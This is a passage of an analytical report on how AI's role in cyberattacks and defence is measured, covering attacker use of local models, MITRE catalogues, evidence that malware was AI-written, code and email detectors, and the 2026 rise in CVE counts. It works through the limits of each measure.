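The finished code may not show whether AI helped write it either, since a person and a model can write the same lines. Some code does contain clues, which the next section examines.

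An AI company's logs can record the help if the builder used its model. This is why the most informative figure on tool building came from a company's own records. In Anthropic's study, 69% of the accounts sought help with developing attack tools. But if a builder runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no company receives his requests, so none can log them.

The clearest evidence of attackers setting up such models concerns Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported on several months of logs from servers the group used to control its malware. Genians found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running language models locally. Ollama had left key files that it creates only when someone first starts it, so the group had run the program, not just downloaded it. GPT4All had left a database that it creates when a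 user connects it to a collection of documents. The group had also gathered speech-recognition software, Korean-language tutorials and components for building AI agents.

Genians concluded that the group was still "researching and acquiring the knowledge" to fit existing AI into its attacks, and found no sign that the group had trained a model. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* was less careful. It said the hackers had found a way to "supercharge" their activities and described the speech-recognition software as text-to-speech. It also called Ollama, GPT4All and Msty "three LLMs", though none of them is a language model. Genians had found preparation and some AI-made documents that the group used as bait, but someone who read only the news report could think the company had caught finished attack tools built with local models.

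In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the commentator cyberwarrior76 argues that AI companies had been the most reliable source on attackers' AI use for two years, and that local models leave those companies unable to see any of it. That overstates the loss in Kimsuky's case. The same logs show someone typing a question in Korean, translating it into English and pasting it into ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have seen some of the group's questions. The group also used Cursor, an AI coding tool, while testing whether its malware uploaded data correctly. But opening a file in Cursor does not mean that AI wrote it, so even these unusually detailed logs do not establish how much of the malware came from a model.

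Investigators learned even this much only because they could read the group's own logs. A victim's records would show a disguised shortcut file, some commands and a connection to the code-sharing site GitHub. Genians' follow-up, *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, relied instead on 29 decoy documents, 11 of them unique, from attacks in August. Some named an AI coding agent in their hidden properties, and some still contained placeholders such as "(temporary value)". These traces in the decoys don't show who or what wrote the malware.

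### What recording schemes have room for

Several public schemes exist for recording attacks, and a few changed in 2026 to make room for AI.

VERIS, the format Verizon uses to code breaches, describes who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. An investigator can establish these facts from the breached organisation, but Verizon used Anthropic's data to learn what attackers ask AI for. Adding an "AI used" box to breach records would help only when the investigator knows whether the attacker used AI.

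ATT&CK has an entry called "Artificial Intelligence", for attackers who obtain access to AI tools. In the version from April 2026, MITRE listed five examples:

- LazyWiper, which MITRE says people believe a language model wrote, because of nonsensical comments in the code
- the 2025 attacks in Poland in which the attackers used LazyWiper
- APT28's use of LAMEHUG
- the GTG-1002 campaign
- Contagious Interview's images and text

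Two of the five examples on MITRE's list involve LazyWiper, once as a program and once as part of a campaign. MITRE also puts a tool that AI wrote, a tool that calls a model and an agent that ran an intrusion under the same entry, so an analyst who records only the entry's code doesn't record which kind of case it was. MITRE doesn't offer the list as a count, but five public examples are very few next to the 574 accounts that asked Anthropic's models for help with making attack tools.

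MITRE added more AI-related entries during the year. One, *Query Public AI Services*, covers attackers who use AI services to research people and organisations before an attack. MITRE's advice for defenders, *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026), again warns that much of this happens where the target can't see it. Another new entry, "Generate Content", covers text and images that attackers make by hand, buy or produce with AI, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Grouping these together is a sensible way to describe what attackers do, but the entry's code alone can't show whether AI was involved. In October MITRE also added an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

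The abuse of Binance's internal tool fits better in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models do not fully capture how attackers can target or misuse AI. Counting AI-related attacks in ATT&CK alone could therefore miss cases like Binance, but adding the two catalogues together would mix attacks made with AI and attacks on AI systems.

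AI incident databases start from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds articles about AI and uses an AI system to summarise them. Its entry on Bluekit, *AI-Powered Phishing Kits Like Bluekit Drive Surge in Sophisticated Attacks* (2026), states that the kit "directly leads to harm such as credential theft", although Varonis had not seen the kit in a live campaign. The summary also repeats a figure that 86% of recent phishing campaigns use AI, which it attributes only to "reports".

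The monitor even has an entry for AI that blocked fraud. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes defences that Binance says stopped 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts. A count of the monitor's entries partly measures how often journalists write about AI, and they have nothing to report when someone quietly uses a coding assistant to build a tool.

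### One builder, 100 renters, 1,000 victims

Suppose one person uses AI to write a phishing kit and rents it to 100 criminals, who each trick ten people. The kit does not call an AI model, and the renters use no AI. The table shows what different counts would include.

| What someone counts | Total | Recorded as involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned by an AI company | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Phishing kits found by analysts | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on clues in the code |
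| Criminals identified by police | Up to 101 | At most 1 |
| Victims' incident reports | Up to 1,000 | Probably 0 |
| Entries in a news-based AI incident database | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| New CVE entries | 0 | 0 |

All these counts could be accurate. They differ because each uses a different unit, such as a tool, a criminal or a victim.

Suppose police seize the builder's laptop and find his conversations with a coding assistant. An analyst who counts AI-assisted tools adds one, while an analyst who counts the victims of those tools adds 1,000, even though there have been no new attacks. A sudden rise in the victim count could therefore come from a single arrest.

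If the kit had an optional assistant like Bluekit's, anywhere from none to all of the 100 renters might use AI too. If the assistant ran on a commercial model through the builder's account, the AI company would see the renters' use as heavy activity from a single customer. If it ran on an open-weight model on the builder's server, no AI company would see that use.

None of these ratios can be used to correct a real count, because the example's figures, such as one builder for 1,000 victims, are assumptions. EvilTokens had about ten times as many customers as the example assumes, and other kits may never attract any.

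The count of 1,000 victims doesn't measure AI's effect either. Suppose the kit's renters catch 200 people a month, and AI let the builder launch it two months earlier. By any given date, AI would account for at most 400 victims, and fewer if some renters would otherwise have used a rival kit during those two months. If the builder could never have written the kit without AI, the figure could be as high as 1,000.

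### Is recorded use a lower bound?

The number of recorded cases may seem like a minimum, since researchers have confirmed some uses of AI by attackers and, with so much help leaving no record, must have missed others.

The argument works only if the records are mostly right. Let T be the real uses that someone recorded, F the false or duplicate records, and U the real uses that nobody recorded. Then

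recorded use = T + F

actual use = T + U

The recorded number of AI uses is a lower bound on the real number only when the database omits at least as many real uses as it has wrong entries. If 40 of its 100 entries are wrong, 100 is still a lower bound if at least 40 real uses went unrecorded.

F should be small for an AI company's own logs, because the company can see that someone used its model. Some of the users may be legitimate security testers, as Cisco Talos found, but few records would be wrong about whether AI was involved. U is probably large, since it includes everyone who used another company's model or ran one locally. The lower-bound argument is therefore strong for well-documented cases of this kind.

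It is much weaker for figures that pass through press releases and headlines. Three days after Verizon published its report, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, published *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which repeated the mistake of treating the 31% as the share of breaches that were AI-assisted. Verizon had examined more than 22,000 breaches, so this reading would mean that AI assisted over 6,800 of them. AI may have helped in some of them, but the 31% is not evidence that it did.

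Broad labels can have the same effect. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) groups several thefts worth over $600 million in total as attacks that AI enabled, without separating what AI did in each. Adding Binance to such a total would multiply it more than tenfold because one internal tool played a part in one step. Sellers also have reasons to use the label, since a kit's maker can charge for an AI assistant and a security company can attract attention by finding one.

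Surveys of victims are harder to judge. IBM's 2026 study of breach costs found that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, up 56% from the year before, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That implies a share of about 16% in 2025. The article mentions deepfakes, which a victim may recognise, and "AI-enabled malware", which could mean malware that AI wrote or malware that calls a model. Victims have little direct evidence of whether AI wrote the malware, so some answers must be guesses. Some victims will suspect AI where there was none and others will miss it. Nobody knows which error is more common, so the one-in-four figure could be too high or too low.

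A sound lower bound on how often attackers use AI is not a lower bound on the harm it causes, because AI may help with work they could already do. Verizon's comparison with MITRE's catalogue suggested that attackers mostly ask AI for help with techniques that many existing tools already use. Genians likewise found that Kimsuky's ways of getting into victims' computers had changed little. If an experienced programmer has a model write a routine function that he would otherwise have written in an hour, AI has helped to build the tool, but its victims are no worse off.

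Unrecorded help can matter more than recorded help. Someone who rents an attack kit and asks a chatbot to polish one email may leave a clear log but gain very little. A builder who needed a local model to finish his kit may pass the benefit on to 100 customers without leaving any log.

Counting how many attack tools were built with AI will also become less informative as AI coding tools become routine. If nearly every builder uses one, a perfect record would show that nearly every new attack tool is AI-assisted. Researchers would still have to find out how much later those tools would have appeared without AI, how much worse they would have been, and which would never have been built.

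## Telling whether AI wrote a piece of malware or a phishing message

An analyst trying to tell whether AI helped build an attack tool often has only the tool itself as evidence. Published reports rely on four kinds of evidence, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Development records, such as plans, prompts and files that an AI coding tool saved | Which AI tool someone used, and for which code | Investigators rarely get them |
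| Traces of the build process, such as file paths, dates and hidden properties in the finished file | When someone built the file, and sometimes with what software | Most traces name no AI tool |
| Features of the code, such as comments and leftover placeholders | That the code resembles what models write | People write such code too |
| An analyst's impression | That an experienced person suspects AI | Nobody else can check it |

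This order has exceptions. The AI conversations that Cisco Talos recovered from the Turkish-speaking attacker's server did not show that AI helped write his malware. The hidden properties of Kimsuky's decoy documents, however, are good evidence that AI helped make them.

### VoidLink: a case with development records

VoidLink is a set of malicious programs for Linux servers, designed mainly for the cloud. The security company Check Point found the first samples in December 2025. Its first report, *VoidLink*, credited "developers", in the plural, with great technical expertise in several programming languages. It also took their thorough documentation as a sign that they meant to sell VoidLink.

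Check Point then found that the developer had left a directory on his server open to the internet. The directory held source code, plans and files from TRAE SOLO, an AI assistant built into a code editor. Check Point Research's follow-up of 20 January, *VoidLink* (2026), concluded that AI had written almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction.

The editor TRAE automatically saves files that preserve parts of the user's instructions, and the developer seems to have copied these to the server with the code. The plans, written in Chinese, set out coding rules and schedules for three teams. The earliest is dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December records more than 88,000 lines of code, and by then someone had uploaded a working copy to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files. The code follows the written rules very closely, down to the headers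 of individual files. Check Point's researchers also gave the plans to a model in TRAE, and it began to produce code similar in structure and content.

Writing 88,000 lines in a week means about 12,600 a day, far more than one person could type and test. The developer gave the AI some existing code to start from, but Check Point describes it as minimal and thinks the AI rewrote it completely. The VirusTotal upload helps confirm when a working version existed. The start date comes from the developer's own files, so the actual pace would be slower if he had begun earlier and kept the earlier files elsewhere. But Check Point had also watched the malware gain features much faster than the plans allowed for.

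The attempt to recreate the code is weaker evidence, because human programmers following such detailed plans would probably have produced something similar. It does show that a model could write such code. Without the full conversations, nobody can say exactly how much of the code the developer himself wrote or corrected.

VoidLink's plans described about 30 weeks of work, and its developer had a working version in one. That difference isn't a reliable measure of uplift, because an AI wrote the plans and nobody timed a human team on the same project.

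The malware's thorough documentation had suggested a commercial team, but it turned out to be typical of a language model. Check Point's analysts had studied the malware closely and still apparently got the number of developers wrong. They may have been right about the skill involved, since they still describe the developer as capable.

Check Point says it almost never sees a developer's working files, and asks how many other advanced tools developers have built with AI's help without leaving such a record. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) that in her current job she has not taken apart any malware written fully by AI, "at least to my knowledge".

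### The Huntress script: features of the code

On 3 June 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to log in to an organisation's Windows server. Within minutes the attacker ran a script written in PowerShell, a language built into Windows. It listed users, computers and groups from Active Directory, which many Windows networks use to keep track of them. About half an hour later the attacker brought in a program for copying files to cloud storage. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how the security firm reconstructed the script from text recorded in Windows event logs.

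Huntress gives four main reasons for thinking that AI wrote it:

- **The title.** It reads "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Huntress thinks the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the script worked.
- **A placeholder.** The script contained an example server name that nobody had replaced with a real one.
- **Over-engineering.** It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a person would usually choose one or two.
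- **Presentation.** It printed messages in several colours. It also produced a formatted report of what it had collected, which Huntress found an odd thing for a thief to want.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* reported this as fact. AI probably did write much of it, but each sign has another possible explanation. People who share scripts online also like to announce that theirs work and that they have fixed the bugs. Kaye sees placeholder names as a sign of example code from the internet, which malware authors copied by hand long before chatbots. Today a model might supply the same code, so a placeholder suggests that someone copied the code but doesn't show whether it came from a website or a model.

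An IT administrator could have written the five search methods so that one script would work on many networks. Administrators also need lists of users and computers, and a tidy report is more useful to them than to a thief. Huntress's own writer admits to liking the colours.

How much a feature counts as evidence depends on how much more common it is in AI-written scripts than in human-written ones:

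odds after = odds before × P(feature | AI) / P(feature | human)

Suppose 30% of AI-written attack scripts contain an unfilled placeholder, compared with 10% of human-written ones. Finding one then triples the odds that AI wrote the script, so an analyst who started at 50% would move to 75%. Finding four independent features of this strength would multiply the odds by 81 and bring the analyst to about 99%.

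The four signs in this script are probably related. Someone who runs a script without reading it will leave in both the boastful title and the placeholder, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The four signs together may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one or two would be. Huntress also did not report how often any of them appears in scripts from before ChatGPT, so the real ratios are unknown.

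The script is better evidence that the attacker ran code he had barely edited. Even if AI wrote it, he could have got it from someone else who had used the chatbot. AI may also have made little difference to the break-in. Huntress describes the attack as following a familiar pattern, and attackers have long had ready-made tools for exploring Windows networks. This attacker used one, SharpShares, later in the intrusion to look for shared folders.

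Huntress could read the script's text, including its comments. Compiling a program into instructions for the processor removes the comments, so Kaye looks instead at the messages the program writes while running. She suspects AI when these have uniform structure, good spelling and the occasional emoji, though she stresses that people sometimes write this way too.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 files from the company's own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research, and checked how many had appeared on customers' machines. The team included a file if AI was a working part of it or featured in its delivery or branding. The report's term "AI-enabled malware" therefore covers malware written with AI, malware that calls a model, and malware that only borrows AI's name,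 such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

The team then searched customers' data for each file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and found 12 of the 405 files on customers' computers.

Seven of the 12 were variants of FunkSec, according to the report's text. FunkSec is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The report's list of hashes contains eight FunkSec files, and all eight are needed to reach the total of 12, so the team may have counted two of the files as one variant.

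The other four were a fake recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, an information stealer and a file that imitated part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included the imitation file because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait. The information stealer was the final stage of an infection chain that used AI. Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write code like the fake Dropbox installer, but it gives no evidence from the file itself. FunkSec is the only one of the five families for which the report cites researchers' judgement that a model wrote part of the malware.

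Unit 42 also cites file paths that the build software left in FunkSec's files. The paths include project names such as "Funksec", "Darkzone" and "Darkfunk", and the files are dated from 1 to 6 January 2025. Unit 42 thinks that seven builds in six days suggests help from AI. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can change one line and make a new build within minutes. The paths are consistent with one developer reworking the same code under several names, but they would look the same whether or not AI helped write it.

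### Why 97% is not a failure rate

The other 393 files, 97% of the total, did not appear on customers' computers. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, took the result to mean that AI had not made malware more successful. Unit 42 encouraged this interpretation by writing that malware authors had not yet managed to use AI to get malware into defended systems.

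Most of these files were probably never used in an attempted attack, so they should not count towards a failure rate. The largest group consisted of demonstrations and research code. Some demanded ransom at a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money, and many were set to attack only the computer they ran on or private test networks. Other files came from security teams checking whether their defences would detect known AI malware. In a third group, AI appeared only in the branding. Unit 42 does not give the size of each group, but if criminals had tried to use just 40 of the 405 files, the 12 that reached a customer's machine would represent a 30% success rate.

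The sample also leaves out AI-written malware that nobody has recognised as such. Researchers who publish demonstrations of AI malware normally say that it uses AI, but criminals have no reason to. If VoidLink's developer had secured his server, his malware would probably have been left out of a collection like this one.

Another problem is that Unit 42 published in August 2026, but its endpoint data, the records from customers' computers, covered only December 2024 to June 2025. Any file that first appeared after that would count as never having reached a customer. VoidLink dates from late 2025, so it would be missing from this data even if it had been on thousands of machines.

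The search covered only Palo Alto Networks' customers, whose defences may be better than average. It also looked for exact copies, so it could miss a slightly different build of the same malware, which would have a different hash.

A count of files also doesn't measure how far each one spread. The fake recipe app is one of 405 samples, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 says its products blocked the app every time.

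Finally, the study doesn't compare its result with ordinary malware. Public collections hold huge numbers of malicious files, and perhaps only a few per cent of those would appear on the machines of one company's customers in seven months. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether 3% is low, normal or high.

The study is more useful as a warning about public malware collections. If most files with an AI label come from researchers and testers, a rise in the number of these files doesn't mean that attacks have risen. Recorded Future's *State of Security* (2026) supports Unit 42's broader view of 2025. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, developed a scale for the maturity of AI malware and judged most observed use to be at an early stage. This judgement, too, covers only the use that someone had recognised.

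### Kaspersky's findings

By contrast, in a summary of the first half of 2026 published on 30 July, the security company Kaspersky (2026) reported that attackers in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa were increasingly using AI at several stages of their work. It named two groups of attacks in which AI had helped to write malware, FunkSec and RevengeHotels. In RevengeHotels, a 2025 campaign, attackers used language models to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware.

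Kaspersky and Unit 42 agree about FunkSec, and most of the apparent conflict between their findings comes from how they chose their cases. Unit 42 began with files that had some link to AI and asked how many had reached customers. Kaspersky picked examples involving AI from real campaigns, so all of its examples had already reached targets. It didn't say how many samples it had examined or estimate what share AI had written. Neither summary can show whether AI-written malware usually succeeds or fails.

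Kaspersky's later summary does little to settle the question. Both of its named examples involve malware from 2025, so it includes no new case of AI-written malware from the half-year it covers.

Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services between January and early May 2026, 49% of which involved fake ChatGPT applications. It also found more than 15,000 samples of malware posing as AI agents, about 37 times as many files as in Unit 42's whole collection. These figures count attacks and malware that use AI branding, whether or not AI wrote the code, so they belong with the fake installers in Unit 42's third group. They show that attackers use AI's popularity to lure victims.

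### Software that detects AI-written code

Researchers have trained software to recognise AI-written code, which at least makes it possible to measure how often a verdict is wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained two versions of a small language model, one on AI-written files and one on human-written files. Each version estimates how likely the next token is, given the code before it. The detector compares the two estimates:

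score = log p(token | AI version) − log p(token | human version)

A positive score means the token looks more like AI's work. The detector can average the scores over a whole file, or feed them to a second model that classifies blocks of 8 or 16 lines. Xu and colleagues then set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written files.

The table compares the eight-line version with DroidDetect, a detector from the research project *Droid* (2025). The scores are macro F1, which averages how well a detector identifies AI files and human files, from 0 to 100. A detector that labelled every file as human would score between 33 and 40.

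| What AI did | Xu and colleagues | DroidDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file (models used in training) | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| Wrote the whole file (other models) | 90.7 | 80.9 |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 60.8 | 43.7 |
| Reorganised a person's code | 62.9 | 54.9 |
| Filled gaps inside a person's code | 50.4 | 42.2 |

Neither detector lost much accuracy on code from models missing from its training data, though some others did. One that used the same underlying model as Xu and colleagues' detector, but gave the usual single verdict, fell from 79.3 to 71.6. Accuracy fell much more on mixed code. *Droid* had already found that most detectors struggled with code that a model had refined. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixed code is harder to detect because a short AI passage has little effect on the average for a long file, and because a model that continues someone's code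 tends to copy that person's style.

Averaged over all the tests, the detector caught 48% of the files written wholly or partly by AI, and DroidDetect caught 36%. Of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when hardly anyone used AI to write code, between 0.55% and 0.81% set off a false alarm.

When AI use is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of the files it flags. Suppose AI helped write 100 of 10,000 files. A detector that catches 48% of those files and wrongly flags 0.8% of the rest would flag 48 files that AI helped write and 79 that it didn't. If AI had helped write half of the 10,000, about 98% of the flags would be correct. An analyst therefore can't interpret a positive result without some idea of how common AI use is.

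Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their benchmark contains two million code samples from people and 77 models. In one test, they trained detectors on programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tried them on other languages and kinds of software. They judged the detectors' performance "far below practical usability", especially after such changes and on code that mixed human and AI work. They also cite an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, on which some detectors scored above 80% even on code from models absent from their training data. The two results are compatible if changing the language or purpose of the code reduces accuracy more than changing the model that wrote it. Orel and colleagues were not trying to build the best possible detector, so their scores may understate what specialists could achieve.

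Xu and colleagues and Orel and colleagues both tested ordinary code, and malware would be another change of purpose. AICD Bench covers nine languages but not PowerShell, the language of the Huntress script. These detectors also need source code. An investigator who has only a compiled program must reconstruct the source, and Kaye points out that the tools for doing this lose much of the original.

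### How much malicious email AI writes

Estimates for email have a firmer basis because researchers have many messages from before ChatGPT. Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025 (*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, 2025).

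The researchers could not know whether a person or an AI had written any particular message, but they could assume that people wrote nearly all of those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector flags one of these older messages, it is almost certainly wrong, so the share of older messages it flags gives its false-alarm rate. To estimate how often detectors catch AI text, the researchers generated a varied set of emails with language models. All three detectors they tried indicated a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release.

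In general, if *d* is the share of AI-written emails that a detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the true AI-written share is

(share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails, wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and flags 40.5% of a month's spam. The share actually written by AI would be 50%. Known error rates can be used to correct the total in this way, but they can't show whether AI wrote any single email.

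Hao and colleagues used their most precise detector to estimate that AI wrote at least 51% of spam in April 2025 and at least 14% of business email compromise messages, in which the sender typically asks a senior employee for a payment. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) attributes the lower figure to the precision that such attacks require. The figure may also be lower because the messages are often short, which gives a detector less text to analyse.

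The baseline gives the false-alarm rate for people's writing in 2022, and it becomes less reliable over time because people may write differently now. According to Barracuda, AI-written emails are more formal, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language. A criminal who used a better grammar checker or translation program in 2025 might write that way too, and the detector could mistake the email for AI's work. If a few of the older emails came from early language models, however, the researchers would have overestimated the false-alarm rate.

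The sample also includes only messages that Barracuda detected. If AI helps some emails get past its filters, those emails are missing and the estimates are too low. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

The 51% refers to unwanted email in general, much of which may be harmless, and doesn't measure how many people AI helped to deceive. The AI-written messages were no more urgent in tone than the others. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than to change their strategies. The researchers also found signs that attackers were using AI to produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda (2026) was still promoting coverage of the April 2025 figure in February 2026.

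## Defence: measuring AI's part in finding and fixing weaknesses

Defenders use AI too, and their results are easier to count than attackers'. Software makers announce the flaws they fix, and anyone can read the CVE catalogue. But these records are a much better measure of how many flaws people find than of how many machines end up safer.

### Five stages of defence

| Stage | What defenders do | What the public can see |
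|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search software for flaws | CVE counts and software makers' own totals |
| Confirming | Check that a suspected flaw is real and how serious it is | Verdicts that some maintainers and AI companies publish |
| Fixing | Write, test and release a patch | Release notes, security advisories and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard |
| Installing | Get the patch onto the machines that need it | Scans for vulnerable machines on the open internet; companies hold most other data privately |
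| Detecting | Notice intruders and respond to them | Benchmarks, case studies and trials with analysts |

A gain at one stage can be lost at the next. If AI doubles the number of flaws a company finds, but its programmers can fix only as many as before, most of the extra flaws are left waiting to be fixed.

An early test, the AI Cyber Challenge, covered the first three stages together. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA had teams build systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Of the flaws the organisers had planted, the systems in the final found 54 and patched 43. The organisers knew how many the systems had missed, so they could calculate a success rate. A count of flaws found in ordinary software can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many are left.

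### CVE counts since April 2026

Epoch AI tracks 21 notable publishers of CVEs, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Epoch AI (2026) found that these publishers released more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) puts the June total at about 1,500.

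Epoch AI (2026) later revised both figures in that comparison, giving about 1,550 for June and raising the earlier monthly record from roughly 440 to roughly 490. The figures changed because publishers and others score and amend entries after publication. June's total was therefore about 3.2 times the earlier record, and July's total of around 2,500 was about five times that record.

For the months after July, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives totals for every organisation that publishes CVEs, not just the 21.

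| Month | High and critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 6,824 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| September 2026 | 7,748 | 14,922 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

The number of new CVEs rose more than forecasters expected. A projection reported in late September put the year's total at 96,000 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), but the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

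The choice of publishers matters most in April, the month of Anthropic's announcement. The total for the 21 organisations jumped that month to far above its 2025 level, but the total for all publishers fell slightly from March and did not jump until later.

### Do more CVEs mean that AI got better?

These figures don't by themselves show that AI has become much better at finding flaws. The new entries may not reflect new discoveries of similar importance, or people may simply have been searching harder.

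Epoch AI dates each entry by its publication, which may come months after the discovery. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before it was announced on 7 April, so some of its findings probably appeared in March and others well into the summer. Publishing schedules also affect monthly totals. Oracle, one of the 21, issues fixes roughly once a quarter. Its July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Some of these may not have been new or severe, but Oracle's schedule may explain part of the jump from June to July. Comparing July with the previous July avoids that problem, and Oracle's total still rose almost fivefold.

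The number of CVEs depends on the decisions of the hundreds of organisations that can create them, which differ in their rules and in how much time their staff have. The Linux kernel team started issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and soon assigned them to thousands of fixes that it had copied into older versions. This raised the number of CVEs even though Linux had not become less safe.

*Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, by the security company Empirical Security, examines each of the 100 most prolific publishers and reports that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, while others had held steady or declined. Two, VulnCheck and VulnDB, had been accelerating since they began, which suggests that they were expanding their own work rather than reacting to a flood of AI reports. The overall publishing rate had also picked up in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

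This is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole trend, but it doesn't show that AI's effect was small. A few large publishers can account for most of a rise. A publisher that received twice as many reports but had no time to catalogue them would also look steady. Empirical Security wrote that the flood had not yet "fully manifested itself" in the catalogue, so its analysis probably predates the autumn totals.

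Empirical Security also criticised others for picking a group of publishers, adding up their figures and declaring a spike caused by AI. Epoch AI chose its 21 publishers for their importance and their activity since 2020, not for their recent growth. But at least nine of them, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla, took part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The group's results are therefore likely to overstate what happened at software makers without that access.

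Severity scores add a smaller uncertainty. Epoch AI uses the publisher's own score where there is one and otherwise uses someone else's. It counted 497 fewer high and critical flaws in November than in October, but 1,493 of November's entries had no score at the time, so the fall could disappear once someone scores them.

Greater effort is the hardest factor to separate from better AI. Anthropic's credits for running Mythos Preview added to spending, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar programme for trusted partners that began in May, did too.

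Both effects appear on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Vulnerability reports there quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people sending them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Each person therefore sent less than twice as many reports on average, and the rest of the increase came from having more people. Some of those people may have started looking for flaws only because AI made it feasible, in which case the extra effort is also an effect of AI. The whole increase happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that model can't be the main cause.

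AI still very probably explains much of the rise in 2026. Microsoft credited AI for its record 622 fixes in July, and Mozilla has published a breakdown of how it found its bugs. Evidence for other companies is more circumstantial. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, found that Chrome's CVEs were up 563% in the year to mid-May. In *The First CVE Wave* (2026), he only suspected that AI tools were responsible, because Google had not confirmed which tools it used. CVE counts support the claim that people with AI found many more flaws in 2026, but they are weak evidence that the newest model can find flaws its predecessors could not.

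### Mozilla and curl

Two software projects got very different results from Mythos Preview. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. At about the same time, the maintainers of the file-transfer software curl received a Mythos Preview report that led to one low-severity CVE.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 fixes by who or what found the bugs. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Of those 111, about a third were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, about a third were found with other AI models, and the rest were found with methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. In total, Mythos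 Preview found about 308 of the 423, or 73%.

Even that doesn't measure the model alone. Mozilla had built an automated system around an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had already found many unknown flaws. The system gave each of many temporary machines a file to search, and the model had to write a test that proved any bug it reported. Mozilla credits its success to better techniques as well as better models, and it was improving both at once. It also seems to have been fixing more bugs of every kind. The roughly 37 bugs it found in April by methods such as fuzzing exceed its usual monthly total from all sources in 2025.

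Hardly any of this shows in the CVE count. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared CVEs, so three CVEs cover 316 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla notes that some other browser makers don't create CVEs for such bugs at all.

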